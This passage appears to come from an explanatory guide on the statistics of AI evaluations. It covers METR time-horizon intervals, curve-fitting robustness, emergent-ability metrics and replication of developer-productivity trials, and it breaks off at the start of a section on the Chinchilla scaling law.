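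The method used to calculate a 95% confidence interval makes little difference when a model passes about half its tasks. For 7 successes in 14, the standard formula gives 24% to 76%, the Wilson interval 27% to 73% and the exact method 23% to 77%. The choice matters when a model passes or fails almost everything, which is common for new frontier models. They may fail nearly all of the longest tasks or pass nearly all of the rest.

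### Why more runs do not replace more tasks

METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet about eight times on each task, so the six tasks produced about 48 failures. If those failures were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 7%, instead of the 46% that six failures give. But runs of the same task aren't independent. The repeated runs are good evidence that the model can't do these six tasks, but they add no evidence about other tasks of the same length.

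Miller separates the two sources of error. If x is the model's true pass rate on a task, σ² the variance between runs of one task, and K the number of runs per task, then:

variance of the score = (Var(x) + average σ² / K) / n

More runs shrink only the second term, while the first term, the variation between tasks, shrinks only when n grows. On tasks near its limit, GPT-5 always passed about a third and always failed another third. Suppose it passes each of the rest half the time. Then Var(x) is 1/6 and the average σ² is 1/12. With 14 tasks, the error is 26 points with one run each, 22 with six runs each, and 21 even with unlimited runs. Someone who counted the six runs of 14 tasks as 84 separate observations would report 11 points, about half the real error.

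Similar tasks cause the same problem in a milder form. METR's 228 tasks fall into only about 80 families. Statisticians who design surveys measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks per family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The number of tasks divided by the design effect is the effective sample size, which is how many unrelated tasks would be equally informative. METR's families have 2.85 tasks on average. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is about 1.9, and the 228 tasks are as informative as about 118 unrelated ones. This estimate is still too high, because the families range from 1 to 20 tasks and the large ones add very little. At the same correlation, a family of 20 is less informative than two unrelated tasks.

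The correlation of 0.5 is only an illustration, and real values differ widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the correlation on two benchmarks. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems, many questions share a template and differ only in details such as the numbers. The correlation between questions from the same template was about 0.74. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of repairs to open-source software, the correlation between tasks from the same project was about 0.04. At those two values, METR's 228 tasks would be equivalent to 96 and 213 independent tasks, respectively.

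Qiu also tested what happens when an evaluator ignores the correlation. Scores on 100 mathematics problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated all 100 problems as unrelated did not widen, so the share containing the true score fell from 99% to 51%. Miller found the same kind of error in widely used reading tests, where several questions concern one passage. On one test, the correct standard error was three times the one that ignored this grouping, equivalent to having a ninth as many independent questions.

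### What the bootstrap adds

A time horizon comes from a fitted curve and is not an average, so none of these formulas gives its error directly. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average score but appropriate for complicated estimates like this one. METR's bootstrap resamples whole families of tasks, which accounts for the correlation between tasks in the same family.

Some redrawn sets contain harder tasks and give a short horizon, while others give a long one. The interval is lopsided for recent models. Failures on long tasks limit how long the estimated horizon can be. If a model fails many long tasks, every redrawn set contains some of those failures, but if it passes most of them, some sets contain hardly any, and the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task.

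Resampling can't make up for a small sample. Redrawing from six failures always produces six failures, so the bootstrap, like the standard formula, gives an interval of zero width. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, its intervals were also too narrow for small benchmarks. The number of task families matters too. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a set of ten, the 95% intervals contained the true score 85% of the time. With software tasks from two projects, the figure was 53%, and with a single project it was zero, because one project contains no information about how projects differ. METR has about 80 families, which is plenty for the suite as a whole, but far fewer contain tasks long enough to test the newest models.

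### Two published intervals

METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Intervals for earlier models had typically run from about half the estimate to about twice the estimate. The researcher who wrote METR's note on the method's limitations had no idea whether the true value for Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

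METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 by adding tasks, including enough long ones to raise the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to just over 12 hours. The upper limit fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. On a logarithmic scale, the whole interval narrowed by about 40%, slightly more than the one-third that the square-root rule predicts for an increase from 14 tasks to 31.

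The improvement lasted about a week, until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and it passed some of the hardest tasks in the enlarged suite. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for the model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had first estimated about 14.5 hours, and Joel Becker of METR said that adding or removing a single task might have changed that figure to 8 or 20 (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). When METR (2026) later left out the 34 tasks with public descriptions or solutions, the horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7, and nearly all of that drop came from a handful of research engineering tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR attributed the drop to the large effect a few tasks can have on the estimate.

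Even an interval this wide shows that Opus 4.6 probably had a horizon of at least five hours, several times that of any model a year earlier. That gave planners a fairly clear answer about whether models could handle half-day programming tasks, but not about whether the horizon was closer to a day or a week.

Comparisons between models are also somewhat more reliable than overlapping intervals suggest. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, they are probably easy for both models, and much of that error cancels. Kwa and colleagues found that, after allowing for task length, models' results on the same tasks had an average correlation of 0.40. For two equally uncertain models, this correlation reduces the error on the difference to √(1 − 0.40), or 0.77, of what it would be if the results were unrelated. If each model's success rate is uncertain by 18 points, the difference between them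 is uncertain by about 19 points instead of 25. This improvement is modest, and METR advises in its note against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

METR has since measured newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, so the figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 no longer describe the frontier. They are still useful examples of what happens to an interval when models approach the limit of what a test can measure.

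### What the interval leaves out

METR considers the choice of tasks its largest source of uncertainty, and the bootstrap accounts for part of that uncertainty. The interval leaves out several other sources of error.

- **Errors in task length.** METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length. For lengths that researchers estimated without a successful timing, the factor is four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. A rough correction lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, though METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.
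- **Failed human attempts.** METR's task lengths come from people who succeeded. ErnestScribbler found that taking failures into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%, which partly offsets the previous error. Including the uncertainty in human times also widened the intervals by 14%.
- **Kinds of task that the suite lacks.** The bootstrap can redraw only the tasks METR has. It treats them as a random sample, but METR chose them, and no amount of redrawing will produce a task that involves negotiating with a client.
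- **Test conditions.** In January, METR moved to different software for running its tests. Of five models it tried on both systems, two scored significantly higher on the old one.
- **The fitted curve.** Every round assumes the same shape of curve, and other reasonable shapes give different horizons for the strongest models.
- **The choice of models.** For a growth rate, every round uses the same models and release dates. The interval doesn't include the possibility that companies might have released a slightly better or worse model, or released it three months later.

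These errors push the estimate in different directions, so the true horizon could be higher or lower than the published one. The published interval is best read as the minimum range of uncertainty.

### Why a growth rate can be firmer than a level

The version 1.1 suite gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of 60 minutes, with an interval from 32 to 106, so the true value could easily be about half as long or three quarters longer. But Kwa and colleagues calculated a doubling time of 212 days with an interval of only 19% in either direction. That interval is narrower partly because an error shared by all models doesn't change the slope, and partly because the trend covers an enormous range.

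From 2019 to late 2025, horizons grew roughly 10,000-fold, from about two seconds to about five hours, which is about 13.3 doublings. If METR's figure for the newest model is twice the true value and its figure for the oldest is right, the true growth is 12.3 doublings, or 7.5% fewer. METR's later estimate of the doubling time for the whole period would then rise from 196 days to about 212. A trend fitted through many models would change even less, because it also depends on the other points.

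If horizons appear to double three times in one year, the apparent doubling time is four months. The same twofold error in the newest model's horizon could add or remove one of those doublings. The doubling time would be six months if the true horizon were half the measured value, and three months if it were twice the measured value. Over one year, this error can create an apparent acceleration or hide a real one, though it hardly matters over six years.

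METR's figures show the same pattern. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time for the whole period stayed at 196 days, while its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For the period since 2024, METR published doubling times without error bars.

A short window also contains fewer models, and models scatter around any trend line. If companies release models at a steady rate, the resulting error in the slope is inversely proportional to the window's length raised to the power 1.5, so cutting the window to a quarter of its length makes the error eight times as large. More frequent releases in recent years have offset some of this, but a claim that the pace has just changed still depends on the shortest and noisiest part of the record.

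Opus 4.6, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, came out about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour. That growth implies a doubling time of a little over three months. The doubling time would be five months if the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was at the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, and two months if it was at the top, 66 hours. Even five months is faster than the long-run doubling time of six and a half months, so the comparison gives some support to the view that progress had sped up, but the interval is too wide to show by how much. The comparison also probably overstates growth, because it ends with the model that held the record at the time, and the top model in a noisy ranking is often there partly by luck.

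## Whether the analysis choices produced the result

A bootstrap redraws the data but keeps the analysis fixed, so testing the analysis choices requires a robustness check. Someone changes one choice that a competent researcher could have made differently, recalculates with the same data, and checks whether the conclusion changes. Turning thousands of passes and failures into a time horizon involves many such choices, including the shape of the success curve, the weight of each task family, and the treatment of people who gave up.

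In their 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues checked their trend by leaving out the seconds-long tasks written for the oldest models and using only models from 2023 to 2025. The resulting growth rate was within 11% of the longer trend's.

### The regularization mistake

METR did a much larger check after finding an error in its own regularization setting. In a March 2026 note, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, it explained the error and tested other choices that might matter as much.

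The fitting procedure should pick the horizon h and slope β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Until 3 March, METR's software also subtracted a penalty proportional to β². The penalty was larger for steeper curves, so every fitted curve came out slightly too flat.

Flattening a curve can lengthen or shorten the 50% horizon, depending on the model's strength. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the results on those tasks fix the left side of the curve, and a gentler slope then reaches 50% at a longer task length. For example, if the data establish that a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours, where β is the slope. That is 8 hours at a slope of 1 and 11.3 hours at a slope of 0.8. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than the horizon, and flattening the curve usually shortens it.

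Correcting the mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less, so the error had also made growth look slightly too fast. A 20% cut at the end of a trend removes about a third of a doubling. If the trend showed three doublings in a year, the cut would change the doubling time from 4 months to about 4.5.

### Why failing easy tasks can raise a horizon

The logistic curve predicts almost no failures on short tasks. For a model with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the predicted odds of passing a one-minute task are 720 to 1. But models sometimes fail trivial tasks, and the fitting procedure heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of tasks and the model passes 90% of them, the average log-likelihood is −0.69 per run, about the same as if the curve had predicted a coin toss every time. The procedure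 reduces this penalty by flattening the whole curve, which moves a strong model's 50% point toward longer tasks.

METR demonstrated the effect by changing every Claude Opus 4.6 failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success and refitting the curve. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. No other model's 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because Opus 4.6 was closest to the end of the task suite, where there are few long tasks to constrain the right side of the curve.

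METR noted in January that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, because that improvement also flattens the curve.

### A dozen curves for one model

METR then fitted Opus 4.6's results with eleven alternatives to its standard curve. One gave every model the same slope. Another multiplied the predicted success rate by 0.995, because people also fail about one trivial task in every 100 or 200. Others used curves with thicker tails, or minimized squared errors, which makes a few surprising failures much less influential. Four assumed no formula and smoothed the observed success rates.

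The resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Most alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35% for recent models. Reasonable choices still generally kept it within the published interval, which ran from 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

To compare the curves, METR left out one task family at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the results on the missing family. The curve that used the same slope for every model predicted best. Estimating a separate slope for each model seems to add more noise than information. METR's figures imply that the shared-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes, compared with the headline figure of 12 hours.

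The assumed logistic curve determines how many hours an extra success adds to a model's horizon, but it cannot by itself produce an upward trend. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the fit does not use release dates. If next year's models solved no more tasks than this year's, their horizons would stay flat whatever the curve. This weakens the argument in *How to game the METR plot* that once analysts assume a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost automatically extend the straight line of the exponential trend. The essay's point about selection is stronger, since METR mostly adds models that it expects to advance the frontier, and changing the curve does not correct for that.

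### Which tasks count, and how long they are

Restricting the analysis to private tasks is another reasonable choice, because a developer could have trained on public ones. For most models, this changes the 50% horizon by only 5–10%. But Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7, almost entirely because of the five tasks in METR's suite from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine learning research. On four of these tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in between none and half of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100%. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorized the tasks, and the model is strong at similar optimization problems elsewhere. The successes therefore look real, but nearly five hours of the model's horizon depend mostly on just five tasks.

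How long the tasks take humans is also uncertain. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by someone who wrote a task for METR's main collection of software tasks, reports that METR's data listed the easy version of that task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours.

Random errors in estimated task times make the longest recorded times too high on average, because some tasks are among the longest only because someone overestimated them. A strong model that passes "20-hour" tasks may therefore be passing some that take 10 hours. METR first capped every task's recorded time at eight hours, which lowered recent horizons by 10–15%. Some models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few wildly overestimated tasks cannot explain the high figures.

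METR's other method, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), adds noise to estimate the effect of removing it. METR multiplied the task lengths by random errors, refitted the curve, and repeated this with different amounts of noise. The horizon tended to rise as the noise increased. Extending that relationship back to the point where the original noise would be gone gives a corrected horizon. The method is shaky because it extrapolates beyond any data. In some simulations, extra noise had no effect, and in others it more than doubled the horizon.

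Applying the corrections together gives a different picture from applying them singly.

| Version of the Opus 4.6 estimate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, all tasks, corrected for noise | 7 h 38 min |
| Common slope, all tasks, corrected for noise | 7 h 51 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min |

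The noise correction takes 36% off the standard estimate but only 6% off the estimate with a common slope, so the noise correction and the common slope partly fix the same problem, and their effects should not be added up. Combining the noise correction with private tasks does lower the horizon further, to between 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 36 minutes across four curves, which is at the bottom of the published interval. Changing only one thing at a time would not have shown this. The five-hour figure shows how far defensible choices can lower the estimate, but it is not a better estimate than 12 hours, because METR did not include every adjustment that could raise the estimate, such as the allowance for failed human attempts that ErnestScribbler later made.

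It also helps to look at results that don't depend on a fitted curve. Cotra counted 19 software tasks in the suite with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. These counts still depend on the estimated lengths, but not on a penalty on β.

### What a doubling means

METR's curve assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time, so that each doubling of length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a flexible curve, which could bend but never fall:

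log odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of one AI model, t is the time the task takes a human, and f converts that time into difficulty. METR had also tried flexible curves, but fitted a separate one to each model. Nguyen and Fithian used one f for all 26 models, so every model's results helped determine the shape of f.

The shared curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. On average, a 25-minute task in METR's suite is barely harder for AI than a three-minute one, so a small gain in ability can raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30. That is a tenfold increase, or 3.3 doublings. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes much more improvement.

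The evidence for the new curve is good. Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both main versions of their analysis beat METR's common-slope curve on all 12 accuracy measures, though for most individual AI models the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincided, so the correction matters little to a reader interested only in the latest horizon.

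The long-run trend also holds. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted ability (α) directly, with suitable scaling, it matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. METR's straight line can't fit the flat stretch, so its numbers seem to track ability more closely than they track actual minutes of human work. Equal steps on METR's chart are then roughly equal steps in ability, even where the labels in minutes are wrong.

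Nobody knows whether the relationship between task length and difficulty for AI stays straight beyond 30 hours, where the analyzed task suite ends. If week-long tasks were little harder for AI than two-day tasks, a modest improvement could produce a large jump in the measured horizon, and a curve that assumes a straight line would not show why.

### Choices that leave the growth rate alone, and choices that change it

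METR's method treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, even if only one or two people finished the task or a researcher guessed the time. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of 29 November 2026 allowed for errors in those times, which shifted the horizons but hardly changed the doubling times.

METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, a bias that the public data could not reveal. Suppose those who timed the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who timed the one-hour tasks. A typical person would then need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks, and a model that appeared to go from one hour to eight in a year would have gone from one to 16. That is four doublings instead of three, so the doubling time would be three months instead of four. The growth rate stayed stable in the other tests, but that does not rule out this bias, because the error grows with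 task length. ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data needed to test it.

Changing the definition of the horizon can alter the growth rate far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. People also succeed less often on longer tasks, so this horizon is the task length at which the human and model success curves cross. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same period.

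Geometry can explain much of the difference. When two curves have nearly equal slopes, a small shift in one moves their crossing point a long way. With constant slopes, each doubling of the ordinary horizon becomes 1/(1 − r) doublings of the new one, where r is the human slope divided by the model's. An r of 0.72 would shorten the doubling time from 6.8 months to 1.9. The question behind the new measure is reasonable, but the measure magnifies any error in the human curve by the same factor. That curve is hard to estimate because some people give up on a task for lack of time or interest.

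Extrapolations are even more sensitive to analysis choices. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four kinds of growth curve to METR's data. The curves matched past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. The choice of curve therefore determines a long-range forecast, and the data provide almost no basis for choosing. Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long, whereas most of METR's own alternative analyses made them longer. A decision that needs 80% reliability should not rest on either set of estimates.

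### The dispute over emergent abilities

An earlier argument about AI progress depended on the scoring rule. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared in larger ones. On some tasks, performance stayed at random guessing as models grew and then rose steeply, so a trend measured on small models would not predict what a larger one could do.

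Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the metric could have created the appearance of jumps. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes their argument that all-or-nothing scores such as exact match show sharp jumps while the probabilities models give to each correct piece of text improve smoothly.

If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

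| Digits right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

Each row is one generation of models, and each generation gets about ten percentage points more of the digits right than the one before. If only whole answers count, the first three generations appear unable to do the task and the last gains 55 points, even though its digit accuracy rose by about as much as in earlier generations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which an underlying score rises steadily but the benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold, so the reported result goes from 0 to 1 in a single step.

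The same arithmetic can produce a smooth exponential on METR's chart. If a model has a fixed chance e of making a fatal error at each step of a task, its success rate falls to 50% after about 0.69/e steps. Cutting the error rate from 2% to 1% doubles that length, from 34 steps to 69. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, METR's chart would therefore show steady doubling, while another benchmark would show a sudden leap.

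Schaeffer's explanation did not cover every case. Wei and colleagues had already rescored three of their text-generation tasks with metrics that give partial credit, and the jumps remained. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) tested models at intermediate points in training on two multiple-choice exams. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which averages the squared errors in the predicted probabilities. On all three measures, performance began to improve only after pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

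*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) tested the role of chance in training by comparing models trained on addition from different random starting points. The models' results fell into two clusters instead of spreading out evenly. The clusters remained under a continuous measure, the largest error on any single part of the answer, so apparently only some of the models had learned the method for adding.

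Smooth curves can also mislead. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes a hypothesis that models learn many small skills abruptly but at different times, which makes the average smooth. If this is right, a steady overall trend does not guarantee that any particular ability will arrive gradually. The paper's experiments support the idea of distinct skills, since altering a few of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, brought out an ability before it appeared naturally.

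By November 2026, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* had concluded that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. Researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous metrics, in losses on individual examples, and inside models during training. They don't yet know which changes in behavior reflect a real change in a model's internal workings. When a new benchmark result shows a jump on a pass-or-fail score, the jump needs support from a continuous score before it counts as a jump in ability.

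### Checks for an afternoon

METR publishes its analysis code and data, and coding agents have made reanalysis quick. AI wrote practically all the code for ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) had Claude Opus 5.5 draw new versions of a different graph, which shows the capability scores in METR's November report on Anthropic, with no trend lines, with public models only and with a single family of models. dprkay thought a one-time jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the points quite well, which is a milder acceleration than METR's estimate of about double.

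A reader with the data can do the following:

- Draw the chart without trend lines, and see whether the claimed pattern is still visible.
- Leave out the newest model, then each task family in turn, and note the largest change in the result.
- Give every model the same slope, or skip the curve and use the average success rate among tasks of similar length.
- Cap the longest tasks at eight hours, and separately drop the tasks whose lengths are only estimates.
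- Where partial scores or probabilities are available, use them in place of passes and failures.
- Combine the changes that moved the result in the same direction.

These signs suggest that a result depends on one choice:

- Removing one model or a handful of tasks reverses the conclusion or changes a level by a large factor.
- Nearly all the reasonable alternatives move the estimate the same way.
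- The pattern appears under one scoring rule and disappears under another.
- Improving a model's results would lower its score.
- Several curves fit the past equally well, but only the published one gives the striking forecast.
- The researchers settled on an important setting, such as the date of a trend break, after seeing the data, and report no other version.

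## Whether anyone has replicated it, and how independently

Every reanalysis of METR's time horizons uses the human times that METR collected. If those times are wrong, fitting a better curve won't correct them, and the reanalyses will all share the error even if their results agree. Detecting it requires a replication that redoes more of the original work, including collecting new human times.

### What each kind of check can reveal

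Replications range from rerunning the original code to starting over with a different team and different tasks. The table ranks five kinds from least to most informative.

| Check | Errors it can reveal | Errors it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the original code on the original data | misreported numbers, undocumented steps | bugs in the code, which produce the same wrong answer again |
| Reanalyze the original data with new code | bugs, and results that depend on one analysis choice | wrong task times, faulty scoring, badly chosen tasks or participants |
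| Run the models again on the same tasks | lucky runs, faults in the test software | tasks that are unusually easy for AI or that resemble its training data |
| Have the same team write new tasks | quirks of the original tasks | the team's habits, such as whom it hires to time the tasks |
| Have another team use its own tasks | the original team's habits | biases that the whole field shares, such as a preference for tasks a program can score |

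Replications lower in the table are more independent, so their agreement with the original finding is stronger evidence, but their disagreement is harder to interpret. If the published code doesn't reproduce the published number, the fault is in the code or data, and anyone with access to them can look for it. If another team finds a different growth rate on its own tasks, the cause could be the tasks, the scaffold, the scoring or the choice of models, because all of them changed at once.

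Many real checks fall between two rows. METR's cross-domain study used benchmarks from other groups, but METR's researchers estimated many of the human times, so any tendency to overestimate could have affected both that study and the original. Comparing OpenAI's pretraining loss with Anthropic's is a more independent check because the company and the models differ.

### A slowdown that nobody predicted

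By early 2025, experiments with artificial coding exercises had found speedups of 21% and 56% from AI tools. METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) instead reported a randomized trial on real work, in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, and the programmers had contributed to them for five years on average.

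Each programmer listed jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for that job. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Defining each job before the toss mattered because earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can raise both counts without saving any time, for instance by writing wordier code.

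The trial measured the effect of AI as:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

AI made the work take an estimated 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 features of the trial that might explain the slowdown. They found evidence that five contributed, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten. They also warned that the result did not show that AI is useless in other settings or that later models would slow the same people down.

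### Why striking first results tend to shrink

Suppose people hear about a small study only if its result is clearly different from zero. If the true effect is modest, the study has to overestimate it to get noticed, so the results people hear about are too large on average. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

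*Beyond Power Calculations* (Andrew Gelman and John Carlin, 2014) shows how to estimate how much statistically significant results exaggerate a true effect. An analyst assumes a true effect based on outside evidence, then uses the study's standard error to calculate how large the statistically significant estimates would be on average. Dividing that average by the assumed effect gives the exaggeration.

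METR's 95% confidence interval is 37 percentage points wide, so its standard error is about 37/3.92, or 9.4 points. An estimate must therefore be at least 1.96 × 9.4, or 18.5 points, from zero to be significant. If the true slowdown were 5%, a trial of this size would produce a significant result only 8% of the time. Those significant results would average 23% in size, and about one in 13 would show a speedup.

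| True slowdown | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant results | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8% | 23% | 4.5 times |
| 10% | 19% | 24% | 2.4 times |
| 20% | 56% | 27% | 1.3 times |
| 30% | 89% | 32% | 1.1 times |

About 22 times as many comparable tasks would reduce the standard error to 2 points, and the exaggeration of a true 5% slowdown would fall from 4.5 times to 1.2 times.

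METR's estimated slowdown of 19% is only just above the threshold of 18.5%, so the true slowdown could easily have been smaller. How much to discount the estimate depends on how much selection there was. METR might well have published any result, since a precise estimate near zero would also have been news. But readers also select, by paying more attention to surprising results. A 3% slowdown that might have been chance would have attracted far less attention than a 19% slowdown that contradicted every forecast. The same discount applies to a startling speedup or a sudden acceleration in AI progress.

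Psychology provides the best-known figures on how well first results replicate. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies. Of the original studies, 97% had reported a significant result, but only 36% of the repeats found one. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.

These figures don't transfer directly to AI evaluation. The psychologists repeated experiments with new volunteers, so chance in who took part was a major source of error. An AI evaluator can rerun the same model on the same tasks and will usually get a similar result, but any fault in the tasks will still be there. A high success rate for such reruns would therefore mean less than it does in psychology. Long-run AI trends also involve much larger effects, so even a twofold error hardly changes them. AI tools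 also change much faster than people do, so two studies a year apart can disagree and both be right.

### A follow-up that missed the keenest AI users

METR ran into that last difficulty when it repeated its trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that began in August 2025. Ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones provided more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. The results for both groups differed from the first trial's.

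| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 original programmers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither group's result establishes a speedup by itself. But the change from +19% to −18% is about 2.3 standard errors on a logarithmic scale, assuming the two trials are independent, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole change. Better tools, different tasks and the absence of six of the original programmers could all have contributed.

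The follow-up also shows why it is worth checking the original source. The estimate for the original group changed from 19% more time to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reported that the follow-up left it "essentially unchanged." METR may have caused the confusion by calling the new result "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to read as a slowdown.

The main problem with the follow-up was that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, even though the study paid them to work on tasks they chose themselves. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusals more common. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that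 would take 20 by hand.

A trial makes AI look less useful if programmers hold back the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and 40% on the other 40. The true average saving is 19%. The trial will measure a saving of about 14% if the programmer withholds 20 of the tasks on which AI helps most, and 5% if the programmer withholds all 40.

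Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if the coin toss had assigned them to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Programmers who worked on something else while an AI agent was running found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Programmers held back tasks of this kind from the trial, so the reanalysis supports METR's view that the trial underestimated the benefit. But no reanalysis can recover tasks that were never submitted, so the size of the missing benefit remains unknown.

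METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the effect had changed since early 2025. METR was more confident in its *Progress Report* (2026), writing that the new data suggested "material acceleration" from recent models, though there too it warned that the method had become unreliable. The 19% slowdown remains METR's estimate for one group using the tools of early 2025. The follow-up neither confirmed nor refuted that estimate, and it would be a mistake to quote it as the effect of current tools.

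METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to work without AI or choose their own tasks. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning a model run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This design removes the main sources of bias in the follow-up, but it compares two AI models instead of comparing AI with no AI, and it covers only one task.

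### The Chinchilla scaling law

In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published a finding that influenced how companies trained language models. They trained more than 400 models to learn whether a fixed computing budget was better spent on a larger model or on more training text. They concluded that the two should grow in proportion, with about 20 tokens (pieces of text) for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model). They used this principle to build a model called Chinchilla.

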